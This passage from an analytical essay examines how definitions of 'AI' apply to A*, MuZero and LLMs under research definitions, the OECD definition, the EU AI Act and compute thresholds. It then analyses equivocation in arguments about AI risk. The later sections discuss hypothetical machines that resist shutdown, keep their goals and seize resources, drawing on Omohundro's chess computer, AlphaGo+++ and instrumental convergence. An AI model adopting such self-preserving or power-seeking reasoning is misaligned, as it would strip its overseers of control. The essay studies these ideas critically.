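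A product can also change in any of these properties while keeping its name. If its developer doubles the amount of RLVR used to train the next version, automatic checks may shape more of its behaviour and human text less. If a customer connects it to a bank account, it can immediately take more kinds of action, even though the model's parameters are unchanged.

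## Definitions of AI, tested on the three systems

Whether a system counts as AI depends on the definition, even when we know where the system gets its objective, how much it searches and what actions it can take. Scientists have mostly defined AI to explain what their field should aim for. Lawmakers care more about borderline cases because they need to know whose software has to follow the rules. A* is the hardest of the three systems to classify because it is AI under some definitions and ordinary software under others.

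### Definitions from the laboratory

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon gave the first definition of AI in their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. They described the problem as making a machine behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". *Look* (2025), a paper on AI in the workplace, similarly defines AI as the techniques that allow a computer system to behave intelligently.

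All three systems pass this test, because a person who found the quickest way across an unfamiliar city, taught herself Go or wrote a decent essay would seem intelligent. But a pocket calculator passes too, because anyone who multiplies seven-digit numbers in their head also seems intelligent. The test relies on what impresses people, and arithmetic impresses them much less now that cheap machines can do it.

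In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort earlier definitions of AI by whether the machine should think or act, and whether it should do so like a human or rationally. They choose acting rationally, which avoids comparing the machine with humans. A rational agent picks the action it expects to do best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and what it knew to begin with.

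MuZero fits this definition well. It perceives the board, its performance measure is the result of the game, and it picks moves by their expected value. A* fits only as part of a larger system. On its own, it takes in a graph and returns a route, without perceiving or moving anything. But Shakey, the robot that used it, was an agent.

For an LLM, the answer depends on the performance measure. Suppose a model continues "Lightning never strikes the same place" with "twice". If the measure is how well it predicts what people write, this is the best possible action. If the measure is truth, it is a mistake, since lightning strikes tall buildings many times. Russell and Norvig would accept this, because they offer the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. They point out that even a calculator could be seen as an agent that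 chooses to display "4".

### Measuring intelligence across all environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure instead of a boundary in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
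- μ is an environment that gives rewards. The sum covers every such environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more.

Suppose there were only two environments, noughts and crosses with a 3-bit program and chess with a 5-bit program. (Real programs for them would be far longer.) Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned half the possible reward in both would score 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 × 1/32, or about 0.08. A perfect chess player that couldn't play noughts and crosses would score only about 0.03.

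Legg and Hutter apply this reasoning to Deep Blue, which would score very low because it could only play chess. A copy of MuZero that has finished training on chess would score low for the same reason. MuZero's training method would do better, since it learned three board games and dozens of Atari games, though it would earn little reward during the millions of games it needs to play before it becomes good. A* would score close to zero unless someone turned each environment into a graph for it. An LLM can attempt any game described to it in words, so it would probably score higher than the chess-trained MuZero.

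Calculation can't remove that "probably", because no program can work out K for every environment, and K's value depends on the programming language chosen for the simulations. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this choice makes the measure entirely subjective. A useless agent can score near the top under a suitably contrived language. The formula also sets no minimum score for counting as AI, so a regulator can't use it to decide which systems qualify.

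Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has a much stricter definition. Since the 1990s he has described intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system in his sense has limited computing power and must respond in real time and cope with tasks nobody prepared it for.

A* fails the definition because it assumes that the map is complete and that it has enough memory to finish, and it doesn't learn. MuZero adapts only during training, and only to a task whose form its designers fixed in advance. An LLM's parameters also stay fixed while people use it, but it can adapt within a conversation. If a user explains the rules of a card game she has just invented, the model can play by them until the chat ends, but it retains nothing about the game afterward.

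Wang accepts that his definition leaves out much of what people call AI. A* search, MuZero, and large language models fit it badly or only in part. The system that worries Byrnes, which nobody has built, would fit it well because it would keep learning and building on its own discoveries.

### The AI effect

People often stop calling a technology AI once it works, which is known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually quoted as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, although he said that his own version was about intelligence, not AI. Russell remarked that this had happened to the satnav, which gives driving directions. The OECD's *What is AI?* gives the example of optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into text. The general public no longer thinks of it as AI, even though it uses textbook AI methods.

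Critics sometimes have good reason to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, though AI researchers tend to complain that this moves the goalposts. Before 1997, many people believed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did it with very fast search, and it could only play chess. People who then decided that chess required less intelligence than they had thought were correcting a mistake.

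The effect still distorts any general claim about AI. If people stop calling dependable tools AI, then "AI" at any time refers mostly to the tools they understand and trust least. Someone who asks whether AI has a good safety record will leave out postal sorting machines that have been reading addresses for decades.

### From the OECD to the EU AI Act

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, began work on a definition in 2018. It chose to define "AI system" instead of "AI" because a system is a more tangible subject for policy. Its members revised the definition in November 2023. An AI system is now defined as a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can affect its physical or virtual surroundings.

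The earlier version of the OECD definition mentioned only human-defined objectives and listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The new one drops the reference to humans and adds "content" to the outputs. Both changes suit LLMs. The OECD explains that an objective can be implicit in training data, as when a model learns to imitate human writing, and that the engineers may then not know what objectives the data contain. It lists planning algorithms, game-playing systems and reinforcement learning among the systems with explicit objectives, so the definition covers A* and MuZero as well as LLMs.

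The European Union took over almost the same words for its AI Act of 2024. According to Article 3(1), an AI system:

1. runs on a machine
2. operates with some level of autonomy
3. may adapt after deployment
4. has explicit or implicit objectives
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs
6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions
7. can influence a physical or virtual environment through them

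The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

Most of the seven elements exclude very little. A spreadsheet, for example, runs on a machine, calculates its totals without help and can influence a company's budget. The word "may" makes adaptation optional. *EU*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, criticizes the official explanation of autonomy because it would fit most computer programs, which run by themselves once written. Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers".

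Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system can infer in two ways. It can produce outputs from inputs while people are using it, and its builders can use techniques that derive a model or an algorithm from data or from encoded knowledge. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, names two families of such techniques, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". It also excludes systems that run only on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

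An LLM application is the easiest case. The Commission gives language models that learn to predict the next token as an example of machine learning, and mentions GPT technology again under "content". Strictly, an LLM by itself is a model rather than a system, but a chatbot built on one is clearly covered.

### The case of A*

An argument that the Act covers A* would start with paragraph 39 of the European Commission's guidelines. The paragraph describes logic- and knowledge-based systems as ones that reason from knowledge that experts have encoded, with operations such as sorting, searching and matching. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among these approaches. A road map with costs is encoded knowledge, and A* searches it. No one wrote the route S–A–B–C–G into the program; A* worked it out from the map, which most people would call inferring.

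One could argue that A* falls outside the definition because paragraph 48 of the Commission's guidelines excludes systems based on "classical heuristics", which apply predefined rules or algorithms and don't learn from data. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax and a heuristic evaluation function, as Deep Blue did. A* also uses a heuristic and follows a fixed procedure, every step of which people wrote, and it doesn't learn. Paragraph 42 adds that a system may be doing only basic data processing if people have used it in a settled way for many years, and people have used A* since 1968.

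The first lawyer can answer the point about chess by noting that paragraph 48 describes classical heuristics as ways of finding approximate solutions when exact ones are impractical. A* with an admissible heuristic doesn't fit that description because it finds the exact solution, whereas weighted A* does fit because it accepts a slightly worse route to save time. On this reading, A* would be an AI system and weighted A* would be ordinary software, although a programmer can turn the first into the second by multiplying its heuristic by a constant.

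If A* and minimax are both outside the definition, as the second lawyer argues, it is hard to think of a search method that paragraph 39 brings inside it. This counts against the second lawyer's reading, because lawyers don't like to treat words as having no effect. Adding machine learning to A* might not settle whether it is covered, because paragraph 42 also excludes some systems that speed up optimisation with "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". A company that trained a neural network to supply A*'s heuristic could argue that its software was still outside the Act, even though the Commission elsewhere treats learning from data as the clearest sign of AI.

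Neither lawyer has a winning argument. The guidelines allow for this disagreement, since the European Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and rules out any complete list of what is in or out. The guidelines are also not binding (paragraph 7), and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

For most satnavs the answer makes no practical difference, because the Act places no duties on the vast majority of AI systems. It could matter for ambulances, because the Act lists dispatching emergency services as a high-risk use. If a control room uses a program that finds the nearest ambulance with A* and sends it out, the supplier may face many legal duties or none, depending on whether the program "infers".

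The OECD and the Commission also seem to disagree about whether Deep Blue is AI, though their definitions are almost the same. The OECD cites it as an AI system that finds good moves through its "prodigious ability to reason" about how the game might continue. Deep Blue would be a classical heuristic program under the Commission's chess example. The OECD had already acknowledged that there is no clear line between AI and other software, only a continuum of features.

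### MuZero in a game and in a video encoder

MuZero is clearly an AI system under the EU AI Act when it plays games. The European Commission counts systems that learn by trial and error from a reward as AI, and gives cumulative reward as an example of an explicit objective.

The version of MuZero that chooses compression settings for YouTube is less certain to qualify as AI. In paragraph 44, the Commission excludes a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate power and bandwidth. MuZero does a similar job when it allocates the data in a video file among its frames. The Commission excludes such systems because the learning only makes an established computation more efficient, without adjusting the system's "decision making models in an intelligent way". Google could argue that MuZero likewise only makes an ordinary video encoder more efficient.

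The argument for including MuZero is stronger than the argument for excluding it. MuZero beat the standard method for choosing settings, whereas the satellite system in the example performs about as well as established methods. MuZero also replaced the standard method, while the excluded systems speed up such a method or supply numbers to it. MuZero learned its policy entirely through reinforcement learning, and that policy makes the decision for every frame. MuZero had also not already been in use for many years.

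Still, it is odd that the question arises, because MuZero learned to compress video in much the same way as it learned Go. If the Commission's exclusion covered the video encoder but not the Go player, the difference would lie in the task someone gave the program. Linklaters makes the same complaint about some weather models, whose exclusion seems to depend on a subjective view of their purpose rather than an objective assessment of the technology.

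### Logistic regression and the critics

The sharpest dispute over the guidelines is whether logistic regression, a much simpler method than MuZero, counts as AI. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of several facts and turns it into a probability, using the same curve that converts a reward model's scores into a predicted preference. A bank might use it to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, learning from past loans how much weight to give income, existing debts and missed payments. Credit scoring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the answer matters to banks.

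*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer? (2026)* reports that industry representatives repeatedly told the Commission they doubted whether regression counts as AI, and that the Commission's guidelines have not removed the uncertainty among companies or regulators. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines mentions linear and logistic regression in a sentence about systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods". The grammar leaves it unclear whether the definition excludes every use of regression or only its use for that purpose.

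The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) takes the narrower view. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), published days after the first version of the guidelines, argues that logistic regression is excluded only where it helps with mathematical optimisation. In ICCL's view, the Act covers logistic regression when a public authority uses it to decide who gets benefits, because it then shapes decisions about people.

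The ICCL also finds a contradiction. According to Recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables any one of "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission concedes that the excluded methods can infer, but says they do not go beyond basic data processing. The ICCL is right that these statements are hard to reconcile, because fitting weights to past loans is learning by any normal standard.

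Linklaters objects most strongly to the reasons given. It calls the test of many years' use bizarre, because a system's age has nothing to do with whether it infers. It suspects the test echoes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, author of *What Computers Still Can't Do*, and the notion that AI is anything computers still can't do. That would make the AI effect part of how a law is interpreted. Taken literally, the test would also mean that chatbots could become ordinary software by the 2040s because people had used them for long enough.

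The Commission also excludes machine learning systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, such as predicting the historical average. The ICCL objects that performance is no reason to reclassify a technique. There is some reason to exempt trivial programs, but this test gives strange results. A neural network that predicts tomorrow's temperature might not count as AI in Singapore, where last week's average may do almost as well, but would count in Chicago, where temperatures change more from day to day.

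The July 2025 text of the guidelines kept the sentences that the ICCL had criticised in February. Linklaters is less concerned than the ICCL. Its lawyers say the Act's heavy duties apply to only a few kinds of use, and they expect most systems sophisticated enough for those uses to be obvious cases of AI. Logistic regression in credit scoring is an exception, because the method is simple but the use is high-risk.

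### The list in the first draft

The EU once had an answer for A*. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act had an annex that listed the techniques that counted as AI. Sun and colleagues give its three categories:

- machine learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

A* was clearly in the third category, and so was logistic regression, as a statistical approach. The list would have avoided the argument about inference, but it covered a great deal of ordinary software. A supermarket that used an optimisation routine to plan its deliveries would have been running an AI system. A list of techniques also has to be updated whenever researchers invent a new one.

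A later draft narrowed the list to the first two categories, though *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* notes that this draft counted logistic regression as machine learning. The final Act has no list, and its recital keeps the first two categories without mentioning search. Paragraph 39 of the guidelines then placed "search and optimisation methods" in the logic- and knowledge-based category. The uncertainty about A* arises partly because lawmakers removed the third category from the law and officials restored only its search and optimisation methods, in guidelines that are not binding.

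### Counting operations instead

Lawmakers who worry about extreme risks have largely stopped trying to distinguish AI from other software. They regulate a narrower class of models, which they identify by the amount of computation used in training.

The 2021 draft had no chapter on such models. The EU's member states and the European Parliament added one later, and the result, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) puts it, is a law that regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. (The Act never defines "AI model" on its own.)

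Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model should count if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. For models like LLMs, engineers use an approximation:

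training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. At that rate, training a model with a billion parameters passes 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, however much computation went into training it, and a smaller model can count if it is unusually versatile. The Commission also says that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or video games is not a general-purpose model, because it produces no text or images and can do only one narrow kind of task. This example closely resembles MuZero, which learned to play board games and Atari games. A* isn't trained, so it has no training compute to measure.

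The strictest rules apply above a second threshold, 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The law presumes that a model above it has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models and classes it as posing "systemic risk". This figure was still in the law on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may then argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

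California's threshold is ten times higher. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state passed in September 2025, applies to a "frontier model", meaning a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

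The two laws can classify the same model differently. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well under California's threshold for a frontier model.

Computation is easy to count but is only a rough guide to danger, and the Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the EU's threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and governments. A threshold on training computation also excludes computation used after training, even though a model can solve more problems if its operator pays for longer searches or more attempts.

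These thresholds also reflect the systems that existed when lawmakers wrote them. The EU's rule of thumb picks out LLMs and their relatives because those are the general systems that exist, and it has no test for the combination of reward and planning that Byrnes considers dangerous. A superintelligence that learned mainly from reward, as he expects, would meet the rule only if it also generated language, images or video. It very likely would, and the exception for versatile models might cover it even if it didn't.

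Both laws still use the term "AI", and California's definition of an AI model borrows the OECD's language about inferring outputs from inputs. But a court would probably decide quickly whether a chatbot trained with 10^26 operations "infers", while it might take months to decide whether A* does.

### What researchers, officials and the public mean

Krafft and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI researchers and compared their preferred definitions with those in policy documents. The researchers favoured definitions based on what a system technically does, while those in policy documents were more often based on comparisons with human thought or behaviour. Krafft and colleagues thought this gap could do harm. A definition based on human likeness fits hypothetical future machines better than the software already used to decide who gets a loan, so officials who use such a definition may neglect that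 software.

The newer legal definitions are closer to the ones researchers use. Neither the OECD nor the EU defines an AI system by comparing it with a person, and both definitions cover loan software, with the possible exception of software that uses logistic regression.

The public's usage is harder to measure because survey writers must first decide what counts as AI. In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the Pew Research Center gave about 11,000 American adults a quiz on six everyday uses of AI. In the quiz, 68% identified the use in a fitness tracker, but only 51% identified the spam filter in an email service, and 30% got all six right. The Commission uses a spam filter as a straightforward example of an AI system.

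In late 2024, Gallup asked Americans about six kinds of product that it counted as having AI features, including navigation apps. It found that 99% of people had used at least one in the past week, although 64% didn't realise they were using AI. The 64% figure doesn't distinguish people who may not have known how their navigation app works from those who may have known but didn't call it AI.

The table shows whether each system counts as AI under each of the definitions above. None of the definitions refers to how a system treats people, so meeting one doesn't show whether a system is kind, indifferent or ruthless.

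| Definition | A* | MuZero | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal | yes | yes | yes |
| Russell and Norvig's rational agent | only as part of a larger system | yes | depends on the performance measure |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence (no passing mark) | close to zero | low once trained on one game; higher for the training method | probably higher than a one-game MuZero |
| Wang's adaptation | no | partly, during training | partly, within a conversation |
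| OECD, 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
| EU draft, 2021 | yes | yes | yes |
| EU AI Act, read with the guidelines | arguable either way | yes in games; probably yes in video compression | yes, as part of a system such as a chatbot |
| EU general-purpose AI model | no | no | usually, above 10^23 FLOP |
| California frontier model | no | no | only above 10^26 operations |

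## How a risk argument fails when "AI" changes its meaning

The vagueness of "AI" that makes A* a hard case for lawyers can also hide a flaw in an argument about risk. The flaw is equivocation, which means using one word in two senses within an argument so that the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, mice eat cheese and the device beside a keyboard is a mouse, but it doesn't follow that the device eats cheese. This error is easy to spot because the two senses of "mouse" are so different. The senses of "AI" are close enough that a speaker can switch between them without noticing.

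### A reassuring argument and an alarming one

The reassuring argument goes like this:

1. The AIs we know are not ruthless.
2. A superintelligence will be an AI.
3. So a superintelligence will not be ruthless.

In line 1, "AIs" means chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because those are the AIs people have talked to. In line 2, "an AI" means any machine that thinks, including kinds that nobody has built. If the word means a chatbot in both lines, line 2 becomes a prediction that superintelligence will be a kind of chatbot, which may be true but needs a separate argument. If it means any thinking machine in both lines, experience with chatbots covers only a small part of what line 1 claims.

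The alarming argument makes a similar move in the other direction:

1. AIs maximise an objective by any means available.
2. LLMs are AIs.
3. So LLMs maximise an objective by any means available.

The evidence for line 1 comes mostly from programs that search for high scores or learn from reward. These programs have often scored well in ways their programmers never intended. In line 2, "AIs" means almost anything sold as AI.

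Some older warnings about AI have the same weakness when people apply them to chatbots. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so a programmer who wanted a machine to promote it would have to define it in code. That is a serious problem for a program with a hand-coded objective. But an LLM learns from millions of examples how people use the word, and can usually tell that a parent who wishes for a quiet house doesn't want the children gone. It may still not act on what it understands, but that is a different problem from taking every wish literally.

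### The substitution test

A simple test exposes the shift in both arguments. Replace "AI" in each premise with the narrowest description that the evidence supports, then see whether the premises still connect. The reassuring argument becomes:

1. LLMs trained on human writing, and then trained as assistants, have mostly treated their users decently.
2. A superintelligence will be a machine that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work.

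No conclusion follows from the premises, because they no longer share a term. They would connect if a superintelligence were going to get its dispositions the same way today's assistants do, but the argument leaves out this premise, and Byrnes denies it.

The alarming argument becomes:

1. Programs that choose actions by reinforcement learning or search have often exploited flaws in their objectives.
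2. LLMs learn to predict human text, and most then go through some reinforcement learning.

These premises connect only in part. Dahlgren points out in *AI is not AI is not AI* that Claude is both a language model and a reinforcement learning agent. It is reasonable to conclude that an LLM may learn to exploit flaws in its objective, and that the danger grows with the share of its behaviour that comes from reinforcement learning. This conclusion is much weaker than the original. It also omits "by any means available", because exploiting a bug in a video game doesn't show that a program would do anything to win.

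In July 2026 Byrnes restated his case in a form that passes the test. He claimed that an AGI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or planning would tend to be ruthless, and that many researchers are trying to build one. He said the claim mostly doesn't cover today's LLMs. His premises connect without relying on the word "AI", although they could still be false.

One reader of that post had struggled in a recent talk to explain why any AI would want to take over the world. The reader granted that the older arguments had made a leap by assuming a particular conception of what a powerful AI had to be, and thought a claim about one type of AI was much easier to defend. The reader added that every advance since the first base models had made LLMs more like the dangerous type. That goes too far, since some advances came from pretraining larger models on more text, but people can at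 least check it.

Using the test requires some idea of which differences matter. Someone who wants to resist a conclusion can always narrow the description, from LLMs to Claude, then to Claude answering questions in English last October, until no evidence applies to anything new. A woman who has drunk safely from her kitchen tap for ten years has evidence only about water she has already drunk, but she can still reasonably drink from it tomorrow.

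### Why copper supports predictions and "round and green" doesn't

Things can be sorted in countless ways, and philosophers call the privileged categories natural kinds. The standard examples are fundamental particles, chemical elements and biological species (Brzović, *Natural Kinds*, 2018). If every sample of copper tested so far conducts electricity, the next one almost certainly will too. *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) uses this example and attributes the prediction's success partly to copper being a natural kind.

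The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts such categories with the class of things that are both round and green. This class includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing else in common. Someone who has enjoyed eating twenty round green things therefore can't safely assume that the next one is edible.

Even knowing that something is copper lets us predict only some of its properties. A child who has seen copper only in coins may expect the next piece to be flat and round. The coins conduct electricity because they are copper, but their shape comes from the mint.

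The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to state a general rule for such cases. In his example, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If only past cases mattered, they would support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the first claim implies that an emerald first dug up in 2031 will be blue. Goodman favored "green" because people have long used it to make predictions and have never used "grue". Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) connected the puzzle with an innate human ability to recognize natural kinds.

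Categories of machines can support predictions too. A mechanic who knows one diesel engine can predict a lot about another, even though people designed both. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sides with Goodman in preferring the term "relevant" kinds, and counts types of machinery among them. Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argues that many clusters of properties and many social categories should be treated like natural kinds if they matter for explanation or prediction.

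LLMs are a fairly good category in this sense. Developers build them with similar networks, overlapping training text and similar post-training. Anyone who has used one chatbot can predict that another will write fluently, know something about most subjects and occasionally make things up. Predictions about a model's character are less reliable, because a developer can change it with further training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes that categories are harder to treat as natural kinds when their members change, as viruses and economies do.

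Knowing that a system is called "AI" supports very few predictions about it. A*, MuZero and an LLM are all software, so anyone with a copy of the files can run a second one that works in the same way. A superintelligence on ordinary computers could probably be copied too, but this is true of software in general, including spreadsheets. We can't predict from the label whether a system would be kind or ruthless, because the three systems have no common feature that would make them treat people similarly.

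Philosophers disagree about whether the members of a kind need a common mechanism. Slater (2015) argues in *Natural Kindness* that they don't, as long as they share a stable cluster of properties. Someone could defend the reassuring argument in a similar way. People and chatbots that can hold an intelligent conversation have mostly shown ordinary decency too, and perhaps we can expect that pattern to continue without knowing what explains it.

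A pattern can hold reliably under familiar conditions and break down under new ones. A woman who has spent her life in the tropics may never have seen water freeze outdoors, but she would be wrong to expect the same in Norway in January. If she knew why water freezes, she could predict where the pattern would end. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so understanding where decency comes from would help us predict how one might behave more than finding additional examples of decent chatbots would.

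### Bicycles, rockets and the word "today"

Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review excerpt, describe an imaginary world where the only word for transport is "vehicle". People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are environmentally friendly, without realising that one side is talking about bikes and the other about trucks. Each side is right about its own vehicles, so more evidence about exhaust fumes wouldn't help, but the substitution test would quickly end the argument.

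Two people arguing about whether AI is dangerous can be talking about different things if one has in mind a chatbot that helps with homework and the other a machine that plans its own projects, just as people arguing about whether vehicles are dangerous might have bikes or trucks in mind. The comparison is imperfect in one respect, because a developer can turn a base model into an agent by adding reinforcement learning and tools, while a bike never turns into a truck. People can also agree exactly which future system they mean and still disagree about what it would do.

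Thomas Woodside calls "AI" an indexical, a word like "today" or "I" that refers to different things depending on who uses it and when. He thinks it has usually meant whatever methods produce the most human-like results at the time. It has meant logic programs such as Deep Blue, then machine learning on small datasets collected for one purpose, and, increasingly since about 2012, large neural networks. Sunshine this morning doesn't disprove a forecast of "rain today" in last week's newspaper. Similarly, a statement about "AI" from 2005 may not apply to anything people now think of as "AI".

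Woodside describes how researchers used to worry that a large model would overfit, meaning that it would memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones. Making a model bigger does increase this risk at first, but beyond a certain size the risk falls again. An engineer who assumed that the risk kept rising would have expected GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to be far too big to work. "AI" is a little like "grue", because it covers different sorts of thing at different times, and a rule that fits all the early cases can fail for the later ones.

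Woodside concludes that older work is less relevant than people assume, not that it is irrelevant. Logic programs, older machine learning and neural networks are all still in use. A 1968 result about search still applies to a satnav that uses A*, and a 2015 result about reinforcement learning may apply to an LLM trained extensively with it.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, complains about a shift in meaning between two speakers. When people make claims about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he defines by what it could do, others often reply, "But LLMs can't", and name something that chatbots do badly. Nielsen compares this to "refuting" a claim about rockets by discussing bicycles. He uses "AI" only as a loose name for the activities around developing ASI systems.

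He is right that the failings of LLMs can't refute a claim about ASI, but people who fear ASI have to follow the same rule. They can't establish a claim about ASI by pointing to harmful things LLMs have done, unless they explain what the two kinds of system have in common. Nielsen's definition also doesn't specify how an ASI would work, so we can't infer its character from the definition alone.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

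The word "intelligence" can cause the same trouble as "AI". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

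Line 2 is a short form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He named it after axes at right angles on a graph, because a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. According to the thesis, a very intelligent machine could have a goal as odd as making as many paperclips as possible.

Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence". Line 1 is about general intelligence, which includes all human abilities at a much higher level. Line 2 is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill in finding the means to a given goal. Since the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, they don't support the conclusion.

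Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense throughout. They find line 2 doubtful if "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. People sometimes think about their goals, judge them to be bad and change them. A mind with every human ability should be able to do the same, so a superintelligence that began with the goal of making paperclips might reject it.

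If the word means instrumental intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon doubt line 1. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing program would have to take the wider world into account. In an example by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, a chess computer calculates that it would win more games if it had more computing power and electricity, and if nobody could turn it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason this broadly about how to reach its goal would never examine the goal itself.

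Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". On the standard view, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly can't think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but not the others.

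Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals. But if a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considered protecting ecosystems instead, it could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its original goal.

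Häggström also distinguishes the ability to consider a thought from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese but would be too intelligent to conclude that it is. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then "keeping a promise is better than breaking one, other things being equal" is false for AlphaGo+++. AlphaGo+++ could understand what people mean by the sentence and still have no reason to act on it.

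Häggström takes one exception seriously. If there are objective moral truths, and any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them and would then feel compelled to obey them, the machine would give up its goal of making paperclips. He admits that his own reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a fixed goal is possible. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe, since the true morality might favour replacing them with something that feels more pleasure.

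Häggström successfully rebuts the charge of equivocation. Skill in achieving goals across a wide range of environments includes understanding people, electricity supplies and moral arguments, so both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense. Müller and Cannon's evidence that general intelligence leads to better goals comes from humans, and whether it applies to a machine depends on why humans revise their goals. Häggström suggests that they do so partly because they are confused about what they want.

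But the repaired argument doesn't show that a superintelligence is likely to have dangerous goals. Orthogonality, as Bostrom defined it, is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend this modest claim and then write as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. To estimate how likely dangerous goals are, we have to consider how a superintelligence's builders would train it, and different methods may give different answers.

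### Instrumental convergence and properties that matter more than names

Some risk arguments don't depend on the word "AI". The instrumental convergence thesis, which Omohundro argued for in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, is that certain subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. These include staying in operation, keeping the same goal, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. As Stuart Russell puts it, a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so a sufficiently intelligent one would have a reason to avoid destruction even if nobody had given it a desire to survive.

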